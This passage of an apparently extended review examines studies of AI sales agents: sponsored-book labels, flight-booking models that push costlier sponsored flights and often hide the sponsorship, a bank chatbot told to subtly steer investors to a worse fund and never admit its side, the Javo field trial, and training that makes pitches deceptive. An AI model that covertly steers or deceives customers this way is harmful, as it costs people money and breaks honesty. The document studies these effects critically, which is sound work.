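If noticing protects people so little, a label may not protect them much either. Salvi and colleagues tested this with a strong form of interest disclosure (telling the customer that the seller gains from a particular choice). They warned readers beforehand and labelled each promoted book, and 55.5% of readers still chose a sponsored one.

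The experiment doesn't establish that labels are ineffective. The label and warning were associated with a fall of 5.7 points, with a 95% interval, adjusted for multiple comparisons, from a fall of 15.2 to a rise of 3.8. A fall of 15.2 points would have removed over two-fifths of what persuasion added. Salvi and colleagues planned for enough readers to detect effects of about 10 points, so they could easily have missed a smaller one. They also ran the unlabelled version in January and the labelled one in February, which makes the comparison a little less secure than if they had assigned readers to both at the same time.

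Disclosure did not return readers to the choices they would have made without persuasion. Even with the label, they chose sponsored books 28.6 points more often than in the chat with placement, and the lower end of that interval is 19.5.

The random marking also makes the result harder to interpret. Readers had no strong reason to avoid a book that looked good just because it was labelled "Sponsored", and in this shop they would have gained nothing on average by doing so. Some may have understood the label and bought the book anyway. The low detection scores are also ambiguous. Only 39.9% of readers who saw both the warning and the labels reported any "bias", but people who are used to labelled advertisements may not call them biased. Salvi and colleagues suggest instead that readers saw the labels but didn't connect them to what the chatbot was saying.

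A better test would have the chatbot promote a product that is clearly worse for the customer and disclose the seller's interest in it. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) did this with a bank's chatbot in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* and found that disclosure did not reduce the chatbot's influence. This makes the optimistic reading of the bookshop result harder to defend.

The models also used nearly the same sales strategies with the label as without it, and sometimes presented the sponsorship itself as a sign of quality. A rule that requires a label should at least forbid the agent from explaining the label away.

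### A book or a dollar

Before revealing the study's purpose, the researchers let readers choose between keeping their book and taking $1. Readers in the persuasion versions kept their books about as often as other readers. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of genuine conviction, since people the chatbot had merely worn down should have been quick to take the money.

But most readers in every version took $1 over a book worth several dollars that they had just picked from thousands. The researchers chose $1 because almost everyone in a pilot took $2. Readers evidently didn't care very much which book they got, and a choice that matters so little is probably easy to influence. The result supports the narrower conclusion that steered readers valued their books about as much as unsteered readers did, which is roughly what one would expect when the sponsored books are just as good.

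(In the end everybody received money. The researchers found after collecting the data that they couldn't deliver the eBooks, and paid out the retail price instead. Readers had made their choices expecting a real book.)

The researchers then told readers about the promotion, showed them which books had been sponsored, and let them choose again. In the chat with persuasion, the share keeping the book fell from 37.6% to 32.4%, a net drop of about one in seven of those who had kept it. This modest drop is relevant to how much a right to cancel would help. The figures include readers who had picked an unsponsored book and had less to regret, so the drop among those the chatbot had steered may have been larger.

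Readers who had seen the labels changed their minds just as often, although they had known about the promotion from the start. They apparently learned something new from the explanation, perhaps how hard the chatbot had pushed the sponsored titles. It may also be that anyone who hears that an experiment was about manipulation likes what they chose in it a little less.

### When the promoted product costs more

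A commercial seller promotes the products that earn it the most, and these often cost the customer more. In *The price of advice*, Zac and Gal (2025) studied this by giving 265 people €15 each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and letting them keep whatever they didn't spend. Some used ordinary search, while others got help from ChatGPT, Gemini, or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards more expensive products within the budget.

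People who used any of the chatbots spent more than those who searched, and those who used the steering version spent over €1 more on average. The products they bought were rated no higher on Amazon. Ratings are a crude measure of quality, since buyers may judge a cheap shirt more leniently than an expensive one, but there is no sign that customers got anything for the extra money. The chatbot told one participant who wanted a black T-shirt that a slightly more expensive one would last longer and might save money in the long run. Participants who used AI spent more even though they trusted it less and found the task harder than those who searched.

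The ordinary chatbots raised spending without being told to, which seems to conflict with the bookshop result, where chat by itself made little difference. The results probably differed because of who picked the products. In the bookshop, a search program selected the five books and the chatbot only displayed them. On Amazon, the chatbots suggested products themselves, and Zac and Gal found that they favoured well-known brands, while Amazon's own search favoured best sellers. An AI sales agent can therefore cost customers money through its choice of what to show, even if it describes every product neutrally and nobody at the deploying firm intended it.

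### How models handle a conflict of interest

The bookshop models had instructions to persuade customers. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, studied what models do when the commercial instruction is weaker. They set up 23 models as flight-booking assistants, with instructions that suggested, but did not require, prioritising certain airlines. A simulated user then asked for a recommendation. The sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much as an equivalent one from another airline.

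Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of cases, GPT-5.1 in about 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. Some of the paper's figures for individual models differ between its text and its tables, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any one number. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and their successors may behave differently. No human customers took part, so the results don't show what people would have bought.

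The models recommended the sponsored flight 64.1% of the time on average when details such as occupation suggested that the user was well-off, compared with 48.6% when they suggested that the user was disadvantaged. In the political experiments, personal information could change only the argument, but here it affected which users the models steered toward the more expensive flight.

Wu and colleagues also varied the user's wealth from $400 to $200,000 and the airline's commission from 1% to 20%. They then fitted this equation to each model's choices:

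log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (cheaper price − sponsored price) ÷ user's wealth + γ × commission rate × sponsored price

The log-odds rise with the probability of a sponsored recommendation. α is the model's tendency to favour the sponsored flight regardless of the extra cost or the commission, β is its sensitivity to what the extra cost means for the user, and γ is its sensitivity to what the company earns. Nearly all the models had a moderate to high α. Most also responded to the cost for the user, but their response to the commission was weaker and less consistent. This may be partly because some models recommended the sponsored flight so often that a higher commission could hardly raise the rate.

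A human salesperson on a 20% commission has a stronger motive than one on 1%, so knowing the rate can help a customer. These models' bias came mainly from the instruction to prioritise an airline, so a customer would learn more from hearing that such an instruction exists than from hearing the commission rate.

Models can't be relied on to disclose sponsorship unprompted. In another test, the user asked to book a flight with a particular airline that was not a sponsor, and every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative. When they did, they failed to mention the sponsorship about 65% of the time on average. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers, and outright fabrication was rare in the bookshop test. If the law requires disclosure of the seller's interest, the deploying firm would be wise to put it on the page rather than rely on the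 model to mention it.

Instructing the model to serve the user is not enough either. When Wu and colleagues told models to consider only the user's interests, most shifted towards the user, but many stopped well short of doing so completely. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini shifted towards the sponsor instead, and often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time. A firm that relies on one line of instructions, like "Do not be pushy" in AI-Salesman's prompt, needs to check how that line affects the model it uses.

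The most troubling test involved payday loans, which are short-term and very expensive. A user in serious financial difficulty asked for advice, and the model had instructions to promote payday lenders when this was necessary for the user's benefit. Nine of the ten models tested recommended the lenders at least 60% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did, so a model can evidently follow a commercial instruction in general and still refuse when following it would do harm.

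Customers may have a simple defence in less extreme cases. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) replicated earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve models. In every model, a user request of roughly two dozen words removed the preference for sponsored products, again except for the harmful product. It isn't known whether the request would work against an agent with orders as forceful as the bookshop's, and customers have to know to make it. Fewer than a quarter of the readers in the chat with persuasion noticed any bias, so most would have seen no reason to ask. A deploying firm could remove that difficulty by showing a plain comparison of prices and features before its agent recommends anything.

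## A bank chatbot told to promote the worse fund

The bookshop experiment measured how often a chatbot changed people's choices, but it couldn't show whether this left anyone worse off, because the sponsored books were as good as the rest. Greubel and colleagues instead had people choose between two index funds, which copy a stock market index. One was a dominated product, meaning that it left the buyer worse off than the other in every possible outcome, so buying it was a mistake whatever the buyer's taste for risk.

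The experiment ran online in April and May 2026 with 3,700 participants, of whom 2,300 played investors and the rest played advisers or a bank. The researchers cite a survey of 836 UK private investors in which 43% said they would use AI when deciding where to invest, so the situation is plausible.

### Two funds and one right answer

Each investor received 100 units of play money in each of six periods, and 400 units were worth £1 at the end. They first decided how much of the 100 to put into a fund every period, with a minimum of 15. The rest went into a savings account that paid no interest. In each period the index had a 70% chance of rising by 30% and a 30% chance of falling by 10%.

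Only after fixing the amount did investors see the exact fees. Fund A takes 2 units from each purchase and 9% of the final value. Fund B takes 6 units from each purchase and 3% of the final value. For either fund:

final value = (amount per period − purchase fee) × (1 − final fee) × growth of the index

Both funds follow the same index, so the growth is identical and the first two factors decide which fund is better.

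| Amount per period | Left after fees in fund A | Left after fees in fund B | Better fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 units | 43 × 0.91 = 39.13 | 39 × 0.97 = 37.83 | A |
| 100 units | 98 × 0.91 = 89.18 | 94 × 0.97 = 91.18 | B |

The funds are equal when (amount − 2) × 0.91 = (amount − 6) × 0.97, which is at about 66.7 units. Investors could choose only whole numbers, so A was better for anyone who put in 66 or less and B for anyone who put in 67 or more.

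The choice looks like a trade-off because each fund is cheaper on one of the two fees. Anyone with a calculator could have found the better fund in a minute or two, but 36.3% of the investors who had no advice chose the worse one.

The investors in the experiment may not have tried very hard, because the sums were tiny. Choosing the worse fund cost 3.3% of the final value for someone who put in 45 units and 2.2% for someone who put in 100. With average index growth, those losses come to about 4 pence and 6 pence, and the loss on 66 units was about a tenth of a penny. People choosing a pension would have far more reason to check, since 2.2% of a £50,000 fund is £1,100. Investors in the experiment chose slightly better when more was at stake. But real fund fees also look small, at a fraction of a percentage point a year, and the researchers cite several studies in which real investors bought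 expensive index funds when cheaper equivalents were available.

### A chatbot that could work out the answer

The chatbot ran on GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model. It had the investor's chosen amount and the fees of both funds. When the researchers asked the model in neutral terms which fund was better in 1,000 test cases, it was right 99% of the time. In the experiment, they randomly assigned which fund it had to promote.

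The chatbot was told to use a friendly, everyday tone and to answer in no more than three short sentences. It was not to use formulas, and it was to calculate only if the investor explicitly asked for a simple sum. If investors wanted a recommendation or seemed undecided, it was to "subtly steer" them towards the assigned fund. It was never to change sides or admit that it had a side.

A compliance officer could read most of this prompt without concern. In this case, only a short calculation would have exposed the worse fund. The instruction to avoid formulas ruled that out, though it sounds like consideration for customers who dislike maths.

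Some investors talked with a neutrally presented chatbot and others with one from their bank. A third group got advice from another participant, who earned £2.50 if the investor chose a particular fund. A smaller group got advice on the same terms from people who said they worked as financial advisers.

| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one | Gap |
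|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% | 52.8 points |
| Bank chatbot, interest disclosed | 90.0% | 35.2% | 54.8 points |
| Paid lay advisers | 80.1% | 48.8% | 31.3 points |
| Paid professional advisers | 82.2% | 38.4% | 43.8 points |

Without advice, 63.7% of people chose the better fund. When the neutral chatbot promoted that fund, it prevented about two-thirds of the mistakes people made without advice. When it promoted the worse fund, the share choosing correctly fell by almost half. Both cases used the same model and the same prompt, except for the name of the fund.

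In the quiz with paid persuaders, one model both helped and misled people, and the fund experiment shows the same effect with a product a bank could sell. The experiment gives regulators a reason not to discourage financial chatbots altogether, since customers would lose a real benefit. But that benefit depends on which fund the deploying firm wants to promote. If the promoted fund is as likely to be the worse one as the better one, an average of 60.8% of people would choose correctly, slightly below the share who did so without advice.

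The gap between the two directions is the most reliable figure, because the researchers randomly chose which fund the chatbot promoted to each investor. Comparisons between the groups are less reliable, because the researchers ran the groups one after another on different weekdays and attracted somewhat different people to each. For example, Africans made up 38.3% of the group without advice but only 15.7% of those with lay advisers. Adjusting for such differences barely changed the results. The estimated harm from the neutral chatbot rose from 29.3 to 30.2 points, and the estimated benefit fell from 23.6 to 21.6.

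### Who gained and who lost

Without advice, 87.7% of investors who put in 67 units or more chose correctly, compared with 28.1% of those who put in less, a difference that can't be seen in the average.

Small investors had the most to gain from good advice, and large investors had the most to lose from bad advice. When the neutral chatbot promoted the better fund, 74.4% of small investors chose it, and 85.6% did when the bank's chatbot promoted it. When either chatbot promoted the worse fund, fewer than half of large investors chose the better one, compared with 70.5% when a lay adviser promoted the worse fund.

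*How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026), the University of Bayreuth's press release about the study, presents this as evidence that AI can talk financially capable people out of good decisions. That may overstate how capable the large investors were. They scored somewhat higher on financial literacy, but most people in both groups chose fund B, which has the lower percentage fee and was right only for the large investors. Many of the large investors were probably following a rule of thumb, as Greubel and colleagues suggest.

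People who follow a rule without knowing why it works cannot rebut a friendly adviser who says the other fee matters more. If that is what happened, teaching customers to look for low management fees would do little to protect them from a chatbot, and would have misled the small investors even without one.

### A disclosed interest that changed nothing

Another participant played the bank and received £2.50 if the investor chose the promoted fund. Investors knew that the chatbot came from their bank and that the bank's bonus depended on their choice. Before collecting any data, the researchers predicted that knowing this would make investors more sceptical and weaken the chatbot's influence.

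Disclosure had no measurable effect. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, 35.2% of investors with the bank's version chose correctly, compared with 34.4% of those with the neutral version. The standard error of that difference is 4 points, so disclosure could have protected up to about 9 investors in 100, which would still have undone less than a third of the harm.

The disclosure was weak, however. Investors didn't learn how large the bonus was or which fund triggered it. If they asked about the bank's payment, the chatbot was instructed to reply that it had no information about the exact amount or structure. A customer who knows only that the bank gains from one of the options has reason to be careful but can't tell whether to reject the advice, and half the time the advice was good. The "bank" was also just another participant who could win a small bonus, and investors may not have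 minded that person winning it.

Naming the fund that paid the bank would be a much stronger disclosure. The bookshop experiment used labels that specific, but neither experiment put one on a product that was bad for the customer. A regulator who wants to rely on interest disclosure should test that first. The fund experiment did show that a general notice about the bank's interest is not enough.

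### Chatbots against paid advisers

The bank's chatbot influenced investors more than the lay advisers did. The share of investors who chose correctly was 9.9 percentage points higher with the chatbot than with lay advisers when both promoted the better fund, and 13.6 points lower when both promoted the worse one. Investors in both groups knew that somebody would earn a bonus from their choice.

Lay advisers are easy to beat, though, because many of them probably couldn't have worked out which fund was better, which makes it hard to argue well for either. The professionals are a better comparison, but there were only 200 of them, each advising one investor. With the two chatbot groups combined, the AI beat the professionals by 6.4 points when promoting the better fund, which is only weak evidence of a real difference, and by 3.6 points when promoting the worse fund, which could easily be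 chance.

Professional advisers with £2.50 at stake sold the worse fund about as well as the chatbot did. Human sellers also do this outside experiments, as in a field study cited by Greubel and colleagues in which Indian life insurance agents on commission recommended dominated products. On this evidence, the greater worry about AI sellers in finance is that a bank can give one to every customer, rather than that they push bad products harder than a professional would. Bank of America's assistant Erica uses predefined responses rather than a language model, but it had served nearly 50 million users by August 2025, which gives an idea of how many people a bank's chatbot can reach.

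Stronger models than GPT-5 mini were also available by the time the study appeared. A better model might persuade more people or might refuse the task. In Wu and colleagues' flight-booking tests, models differed widely in how likely they were to favour a sponsor, and GPT-5 mini was among the most likely. When it brought up a sponsored flight that the customer hadn't asked for, it failed to mention the sponsorship in 87% to 98% of cases. But a firm that wants to sell the worse fund can choose a model that will promote it.

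### Three short sentences

Most investors sent one message, received one reply and made their choice. They wrote no more to the chatbots than to the human advisers. The chatbots' replies were longer than the humans' but were limited to three short sentences.

One plausible reason was enough to persuade the bank's customers, which weakens the case for limiting how much a sales agent may write. A word limit might still keep customers from being overwhelmed with reasons. In the political experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI lost its lead over elite debaters when it had to write as briefly and slowly as they did. But after coaching, those debaters moved opinions by 9.7 points, about twice the 4.7 points ordinary online workers managed. An AI that writes as little as a person can therefore still match a very good human persuader, and the bank's customers faced something close to that.

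Greubel and colleagues then looked for what made the chatbots more effective. GPT-5 mini classified the arguments in all 2,000 conversations, and two human reviewers agreed with its labels 90% of the time on a sample. The chatbots talked about fees in 90.8% of conversations and the humans in 80.5%. Humans more often brought up other arguments, such as returns, which were identical before fees. Both were much more successful when they gave a clear recommendation, but they did so about equally often. Neither these differences nor measures of tone, confidence or readability explained the chatbots' lead.

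The researchers asked GPT-5 mini to rate how persuasive each adviser sounded, from 1 to 9, without telling it which were human. The chatbots averaged 6.22 and the humans 4.73. Adjusting for this score reduced the chatbots' lead from 12.2 points to 2.2, but the lead was 6.3 points when the researchers also adjusted for language style.

This amounts to saying that the chatbots persuaded more people because they were more persuasive, and it doesn't identify anything that a rule could forbid. The model that judged the conversations had also written the chatbots' side, but a second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave similar results, so simple favouritism is unlikely. Investors also knew whether they were talking to a machine, and some may have trusted a machine more on a question about numbers.

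The fees may be a better clue. Each fund was cheaper in one respect, so the chatbot could recommend either with a true statement. For example, "Fund A takes less from every purchase" is accurate but bad advice for someone investing 100 units. The researchers didn't check the replies for false claims, so some chatbots may also have called the worse fund cheaper overall. But a ban on false statements would still have let them promote it with true ones.

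### The effect of having a goal

An AI adviser that isn't trying to sell anything seems to have much less influence. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed it with GPT-5.5, which wasn't told to favour any answer, some with another participant, and some got no advice. They rated the AI far more convincing and trustworthy than the human advisers. Yet on average they gave the charity £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences could be due to chance.

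The AI mostly went along with what people already wanted, affirming their plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers. People may also know how generous they want to be, whereas few can tell at a glance which of two fees will cost them more. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the AI in Hackenburg's fundraising experiment was told to raise money and did so very effectively. The goal a firm sets probably matters more than whether it uses a chatbot or a person. The ratings also call for caution, since customers can find an adviser very convincing without changing their minds.

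The goal a model is given also seems to matter more than instructions to use particular tricks. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro hidden goals in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. In the financial experiments, participants divided an imaginary sum, $1,000 in the American version, between a steady fund and a riskier one while the model argued for one of them. Some versions of the model had explicit instructions to use manipulative techniques such as false urgency and appeals to fear. Others had only the goal and an instruction not to deceive.

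Both versions changed more minds than a set of one-sided information cards did, and led more people to stake a small bonus on their chosen mix. The instructions to manipulate made no significant difference on either measure, although they did strengthen the views of people who already leaned toward the model's position. Neither fund was plainly worse, so the results can't show that anyone was harmed. They suggest that a firm could remove every forbidden technique from its prompt and keep most of the effect.

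### Instructions in place of commissions

Greubel and colleagues doubt that the EU's AI Act would stop a chatbot like theirs. The Act requires firms to tell people they are dealing with an AI, but not whose interests it serves. Its ban on manipulative AI applies only when the system impairs people's decisions and significant harm is at least likely, and a loss of 2% or 3% on one customer's savings may not count as significant. Personalised investment advice isn't expressly on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

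Financial law is stricter, since firms that give investment advice have a suitability duty. In the EU, this duty comes from the MiFID II directive, but it may not apply to a chatbot that only recommends where to buy a fund, not which one.

MiFID II also forbids firms from rewarding staff for recommending one investment when another would suit the client better. Greubel and colleagues want regulators to make clear that a comparable limit applies to programming an AI system to favour a product. This seems to be their most useful proposal. A chatbot earns no commission, so a rule about pay doesn't cover it, but an instruction in its prompt has the same effect as a commission. In the experiment, that instruction cost nothing and steered more investors than a £2.50 bonus to a lay adviser did.

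They also suggest screening recommendations for dominated products and using customer feedback to decide which conversations to audit. The feedback would be a weak guide. On a five-point scale, investors rated the neutral chatbot 4.08 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. The difference is real, but the lay advisers averaged only 3.55 across both funds. A bank that investigated its lowest ratings first would have started with the human advisers, including those who had given good advice.

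## A sales agent trained and tried on 100 websites

Between May and September 2026, an AI sales agent called Javo dealt with customers on 100 live websites. These customers were spending their own money, whereas people in the bank and bookshop experiments had little to lose. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports that Javo raised revenue by a tenth and sold as well as human staff at 1.8% of the cost per conversation. Its only author, Tannenbaum, founded and runs the company that sells Javo. The paper does not report study registration, independent statistical review or outside ethics approval.

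The trial still deserves a close look because it is the only one Tannenbaum knows of that randomly assigned real customers to a purpose-trained sales model, a general model or human staff. The paper also gives enough figures for readers to check some against others.

### Learning from what came before a sale

Tannenbaum built Javo by training Qwen3-32B, a freely available model, on 4.6 million conversations in which someone wanted to buy something, make a booking or choose a provider. Tannenbaum states that the users had consented and that the data contained almost no identifying details, but little else about the collection is public. Tannenbaum's earlier study of it, *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026), analysed only 670 commercial conversations.

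In the first stage of training, the model learned to write the seller's next turn from the conversation so far. The second stage used 190,000 pairs of seller turns from similar points in different conversations. In each pair, one turn came before progress, such as a booking or a stated wish to buy, and the other came before the customer stalled or left. This stage made the model more likely to write the kind of turn that came before progress.

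AI-Salesman learned to copy expert salespeople, whereas Javo's second stage rewards whatever tended to come before a sale. That could include turns that answered a question well and turns that glossed over a drawback, and the training data don't distinguish between the two.

Tannenbaum therefore added 34,000 examples of constraints. They taught Javo not to offer discounts the site hadn't approved or make claims missing from the catalogue, and to admit to being an AI when asked and hand over to a person on request.

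### The trial

Software assigned each visitor to a group at random, and returning visitors stayed in the same group. On 80 sites, 20% of visitors saw no agent, 40% saw Javo and 40% saw an agent running GPT-5.2, one of the models in the bookshop experiment. On the other 20 sites, which already had staffed live chat, 10% of visitors saw no agent, and Javo, GPT-5.2 and the site's own staff were each assigned 30%. In all, 14.8 million visitors took part.

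Both AI agents had the same chat window, catalogue tools, output filter and instructions for each site. GPT-5.2 also got advice written by a professional sales trainer. Both agents said in their greeting that they were AI, a disclosure that had sharply reduced purchases in an earlier field experiment. The greeting popped up after 25 seconds on a product page, at most once per visit.

Only about 8% of visitors sent either agent a message. Revenue per visitor counts everyone in a group, including those who ignored the chat, so it measures what a site gains by installing an agent. The conversion rate among chat users shows how well the agent sells once a conversation starts.

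| Comparison | Outcome | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Javo and no agent | Revenue per visitor | +10.0% | +5.1% to +14.9% |
| Javo and no agent | Conversion, all visitors | +8.0% | +4.1% to +11.9% |
| Javo and GPT-5.2 | Conversion, chat users | +21.6% | +16.9% to +26.3% |
| Javo and GPT-5.2 | Revenue per visitor | +16.9% | +11.2% to +22.6% |
| Javo and human staff | Conversion, chat users | +0.5% | −5.0% to +6.0% |

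Javo behaved much more like the human staff than GPT-5.2 did. It asked about the customer's needs before recommending anything in 82% of conversations, compared with 81% for the staff and 61% for GPT-5.2. It raised and resolved an objection in 60%, compared with 57% for the staff and 39% for GPT-5.2. Asking about needs is the first step in a suitability duty, so sales training can teach an agent to collect the right information. But the agent may not use that information for the customer's benefit, and the trial didn't measure how well the purchases fitted the buyers.

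### Figures that don't fit together

Tannenbaum never reports how the GPT-5.2 agent did against no agent at all, but the other results imply an answer:

revenue with GPT-5.2 ÷ revenue with no agent = 1.100 ÷ 1.169 = 0.941

On these figures, installing a GPT-5.2 agent cut revenue by about 6%, though that could be chance because both inputs have wide margins of error. If it isn't chance, the result would be strange, since the model had a sales trainer's advice and access to the whole catalogue. An irritating pop-up can't explain why GPT-5.2 did so much worse than Javo, because both groups saw the same one.

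The 16.9% looks like the weaker of the two inputs. Visitors in the two AI groups had the same experience until they sent a first message, so the whole difference must come from the 8% who chatted. When planning the trial, Tannenbaum assumed that 8% of those chat users would buy, and 2.2% of visitors overall. On those assumptions:

chat users' share of all buyers = 8% × 8% ÷ 2.2% = 29%

expected revenue gain over GPT-5.2 = 29% × 21.6% = about 6%

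Tannenbaum had forecast a gain of 1% to 4%. Much larger orders from Javo's customers could explain the difference, as could chat users accounting for a far larger share of sales than planned, but the published results include neither order sizes nor overall conversion rates. If the true gain was 6%, the GPT-5.2 agent would have raised revenue by 3% or 4% over no agent, which is much easier to believe.

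The margin for judging Javo no worse than human staff also differs between the study's design and its abstract. In the design, the interval for the difference must stay above −10%; in the abstract, the margin is −7%. The lower end of the interval is −5.0%, so Javo passes either way. But a margin is a meaningful test only if the researcher sets it before seeing the results, and without registration nobody can confirm when Tannenbaum chose either one.

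Parity also applies only to people who opened a chat. The AI and human chat windows looked different, so they may have attracted different customers. Besides counting how many people opened each chat, Tannenbaum planned three checks for this, including a comparison of everyone assigned to each group, but reports none of their results.

The dates raise further doubts. The revenue figures are supposed to subtract refunds up to 30 October, yet a copy of the paper with final results existed on 20 October. Ten missing days of refunds would hardly change a five-month total, but Tannenbaum can't have measured the main outcome as defined. The success criteria, supposedly set in advance, include a sales test that Teja, Reddy and colleagues (2026) presented in *SmartSalesBench* only in October, after the trial had ended. Tannenbaum may have seen the test earlier but doesn't mention this. An appendix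 also lists deviations from a "registered plan", although Tannenbaum doesn't claim to have registered one.

The sites weren't typical either, since many came through Tannenbaum's own client network. The 10.0% is best treated as a company's claim about its own product. There is stronger evidence that a chatbot can raise sales at all, because another group of researchers has tested this.

### A chatbot on a shopping platform

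In *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) studied seven uses of AI on a large cross-border shopping platform. The researchers weren't fully independent, as one worked for the platform and two were its consultants. But they published some results unfavorable to the platform, including that AI-written advertisement titles drew fewer views and clicks than the originals.

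One of the seven was a chatbot that answered questions before a purchase. In September and October 2023, 44,614 customers who had asked such a question got either the chatbot or an automatic notice that no customer service was available. The chatbot raised average spending by 16.3%, from about $1.69 to $1.96 per customer. The share who bought something rose from about 6% to just over 7%, while the average order size didn't change significantly.

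A notice that nobody will help is a weak baseline, but Fang and colleagues also compared the chatbot with human staff. Customers spent 3.7% more with the chatbot (95% interval roughly −6% to +14%), which is consistent with Javo's parity, even though the platform's model was more than two years older. When the chatbot passed unresolved questions to a person, customers spent 11.5% more than with human staff alone, but the evidence for that gain is weak.

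Customers who used the chatbot didn't return more of their purchases over the following year, and their product ratings were, if anything, slightly better. This is reassuring, but returning a cheap item across a border can be more trouble than it's worth, so some people probably kept things they regretted buying.

The researchers had no access to the conversations, so they couldn't tell how much of the gain came from useful answers and how much from persuasion. Across the platform's AI tools, the gains were larger for customers who had bought less there before. Those customers have the most to learn from a good answer, but they may also be the easiest to talk into buying something. The sales figures would look the same whether the tools served them better or exploited them.

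### Six cents a conversation

Tannenbaum puts the cost of a conversation at $0.06 with Javo, $0.14 with GPT-5.2 and $3.40 with human staff. The human figure is an employee's full hourly cost divided by the conversations they handle in an hour. Javo's figure covers only running and monitoring the model. It leaves out training, connecting each shop's catalogue, and whatever the company charges for the service, so Javo's full cost is more than 1.8% of the human cost. Still, those items would have to add $3.34 per conversation before Javo cost as much as a person.

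The staff in the comparison were 59 ordinary employees with a median of 25 months in the job. A firm's best salespeople might well have beaten Javo.

The low price cuts the wage bill and also makes it profitable to keep trying reluctant customers for longer. Suppose a shop earns $10 on each sale. Another conversation with a reluctant customer is worthwhile at $3.40 if about one in three succeeds, and at six cents if one in 166 does. Wages used to limit how often a seller tried again, so a rule would have to set that limit instead.

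### What the auditors counted

Tannenbaum committed to calling the trial a success only if returns, complaints and dishonest selling stayed within set limits. Auditors read 2,000 conversations with Javo, 2,000 with GPT-5.2 and 1,000 with human staff, plus any that a monitoring program had flagged or a customer had complained about. They didn't know which group a conversation came from.

| Measure | Javo | Comparison | Limit |
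|---|---|---|---|
| Orders returned | 4.0% | 4.1% with no agent | 0.5 points above no agent |
| Bookings cancelled | 11.9% | 12.2% with no agent | 0.5 points above no agent |
| Complaints per 1,000 visitors | 0.18 | 0.20 with no agent | 0.05 above no agent |
| Unsupported claims, share of agent's turns | 0.15% | 0.56% with GPT-5.2 | 1.0% |
| Unauthorised offers | 0 | 3 with GPT-5.2 | None allowed |
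| Pressure tactics, share of agent's turns | 0.01% | 0.05% with GPT-5.2 | 0.1% |

An unsupported claim is a statement about a product, price, delivery or policy that the site's data don't support. Javo made such claims at a low rate, but it had 452,000 conversations with customers. The median conversation had eight messages. If half of them were Javo's, it would have made about 2,700 unsupported claims. A comparison with human staff would be the most useful one for deciding whether to tolerate that number. Tannenbaum doesn't give it, although auditors read the staff's conversations too.

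On the same assumption, the audited sample held about 8,000 of Javo's turns, so the 0.01% figure for pressure tactics represents roughly one turn. The figure covers only false scarcity, false urgency and invented claims about what other customers do. The auditors' instructions have a separate category for pushing on after a clear refusal, such as making a third offer to someone who is "just browsing", but the paper reports no results for it. A regulator would most want to see the results for that category when a seller can try 166 times.

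This kind of audit would also miss most of the steering that Salvi and colleagues found in the bookshop, because that steering rarely relied on false statements.

The three unauthorised offers show a weakness in the safeguards, because they got past a filter that checked every reply for prices, discounts and policy statements before the customer saw it. Breaches of the rule on discounts also led to pauses on two sites, but Tannenbaum doesn't identify the agent responsible.

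The trial did not include the riskiest kinds of selling. It excluded age-restricted products, and on the three financial advice sites Javo could book consultations but not recommend investments. Low complaint rates for sofas and hotel rooms are weak evidence of how such an agent would sell a loan.

### A better seller that follows policy less well

Tests of Javo with parts of its training removed come before the field trial results. The sales score, from 0 to 10, comes from *Sell More, Play Less* (2026), a test in which models sell to customers simulated by language models. The policy score is the percentage of retail service tasks an agent completes while keeping to the store's rules.

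| Version | Sales score | Policy score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, before training | 5.73 | 65 |
| Imitation stage only | 6.51 | 70 |
| Full training without the constraint examples | 7.13 | 58 |
| Full training | 7.01 | 73 |

Without the constraint examples, Javo sold slightly better but did much worse on store policy, scoring below the untrained model. The drop seems to come from the second training stage, which rewarded turns that led towards a sale, rather than from sales training in general, because the version that only imitated sellers scored better on policy than the untrained model. However, the paper doesn't make clear whether that version had seen the constraint examples, so this explanation is less certain.

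A policy score can fall without the agent becoming more dishonest. The test also requires the agent to complete account tasks with software tools, and training a model on something else can make it worse at these. Tannenbaum didn't test the unconstrained version with real customers, so its rate of false claims or improper discounts is unknown.

Keeping the constraints had little effect on sales, since the difference of 0.12 in sales scores is within the margin of error for Javo's score. It also took few constraint examples, only about 2% of those in the imitation stage. On this evidence, a firm can train an agent to follow store policy without giving up much in sales. But a firm could also leave the examples out, and a regulator would see no sign of a problem in its sales figures.

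### Deception as a by-product

Javo's training used records of what real buyers did, and its designer tried to prevent bad habits. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when a model is trained only to win customers. They gave two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, descriptions of 1,024 electronic products. For each product, each model wrote two one-paragraph sales pitches and was told to stay true to the description. Twenty simulated customers then chose between the two pitches and explained their thoughts.

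One method trained the model on the pitch that most customers preferred, together with the reasoning behind it. The other also trained it to predict what the customers thought, by minimising this quantity:

loss = −log P(winning pitch | product) − sum over customers of log P(customer's thoughts | product, both pitches)

A model lowers the first term by writing more like the winner, and lowers the second by learning what customers liked or disliked. Neither term penalises a false statement. GPT-4o then judged whether pitches for another 1,024 products counted as unfair or deceptive selling.

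| Model and training | Win rate against untrained model | Misleading pitches before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, winning pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
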